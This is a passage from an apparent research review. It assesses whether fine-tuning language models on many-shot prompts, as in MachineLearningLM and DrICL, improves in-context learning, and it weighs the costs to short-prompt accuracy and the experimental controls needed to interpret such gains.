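The trained model's lead over the original Qwen model grew from 6.6 points with 8 demonstrations to 15.2 points with 512. Better formatting alone is unlikely to explain this growth. The random forest improved steadily as demonstrations were added, so the later ones still held useful information, and redundancy doesn't explain why the original Qwen model improved so little.

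But the main comparison is with the original model, not with a copy trained on small tables. Such a copy might also have learned to compare numbers better, which would help more as the number of rows grew. Long training prompts may therefore not have been necessary.

The improvement was also mostly limited to tasks similar to those used in training. MachineLearningLM did poorly on datasets with many more than ten labels, such as recognising 26 letters, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the limit of ten labels in training. It also did poorly on currency forecasting, where the order of the rows matters, because row order didn't matter in the training tables.

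There is little evidence that training on tables helped MachineLearningLM learn from demonstrations in language tasks. On MMLU exam questions, going from 0 to 50 demonstrations raised its accuracy by 2.2 points and the original model's by 2.0. Models may have little to learn from demonstrations of exam questions, so classifying unfamiliar intents would be a better test.

### Costs to other abilities

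The measured losses in performance are mostly small. MachineLearningLM scored 0.4 to 0.8 points lower on MMLU than the original Qwen model. In He and colleagues' experiments, perplexity on 32,000-token passages from books rose from 7.38 to 7.45 after many-shot training and to 7.51 after training with five demonstrations. They take this as evidence that many-shot training preserves long-context ability, but a model can do well on ordinary perplexity while failing to use distant text.

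Many-shot training can also lower accuracy on short prompts. When tested without demonstrations on multiple-choice questions about elementary science, Llama 2 scored 70 per cent after training without demonstrations and 59 per cent after ordinary many-shot training. Training with DrICL, which includes a zero-shot loss, raised the score to 69 per cent. On Clinic-150 and Banking-77, He and colleagues found that training with few demonstrations could work better than training with many when the test prompt had fewer than 200 demonstrations.

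### What a gain from training proves

If fine-tuning on many-shot prompts improves a model's performance on held-out tasks, the original model's architecture and size did not prevent better performance. The gain could come from any of the things this training provides, which include long inputs, runs of demonstrations, correctly formatted answers and practice at inferring a rule. Comparing the model with a copy trained on short prompts controls for the formatting and much of the task practice. Separating the effect of length from that of the run of demonstrations also requires a copy trained on long ordinary documents.

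To separate familiarity with the format from practice at learning from examples, an experimenter could also train two copies of a model, one on many-shot prompts with correct labels and the other on prompts whose earlier labels are random. Training would score only the final question, which would be correctly labelled. The second copy would get used to the format but would have nothing to learn from the examples. If both copies improved equally on many-shot prompts for new tasks, the format would have been the obstacle. If only the first improved, the original model had lacked practice at using the examples.

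Training on the tested task can't settle whether very long many-shot prompts are out of distribution. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and Li (2025) fine-tuned models on one task at a time, with demonstrations in every training prompt. The method consistently matched, and often significantly exceeded, both ordinary fine-tuning and prompting. It is useful for someone with a few thousand examples, but the gain doesn't show that the model would use demonstrations better on another task.

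A failure to improve would not rule out distribution shift either. Both He et al. and Dong et al. used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning and trained far less than in pre-training, so more training might have produced larger gains. Each of these results also comes from the team that proposed the method, using models with about 7 billion parameters. Independent tests on larger models would make the evidence much stronger.
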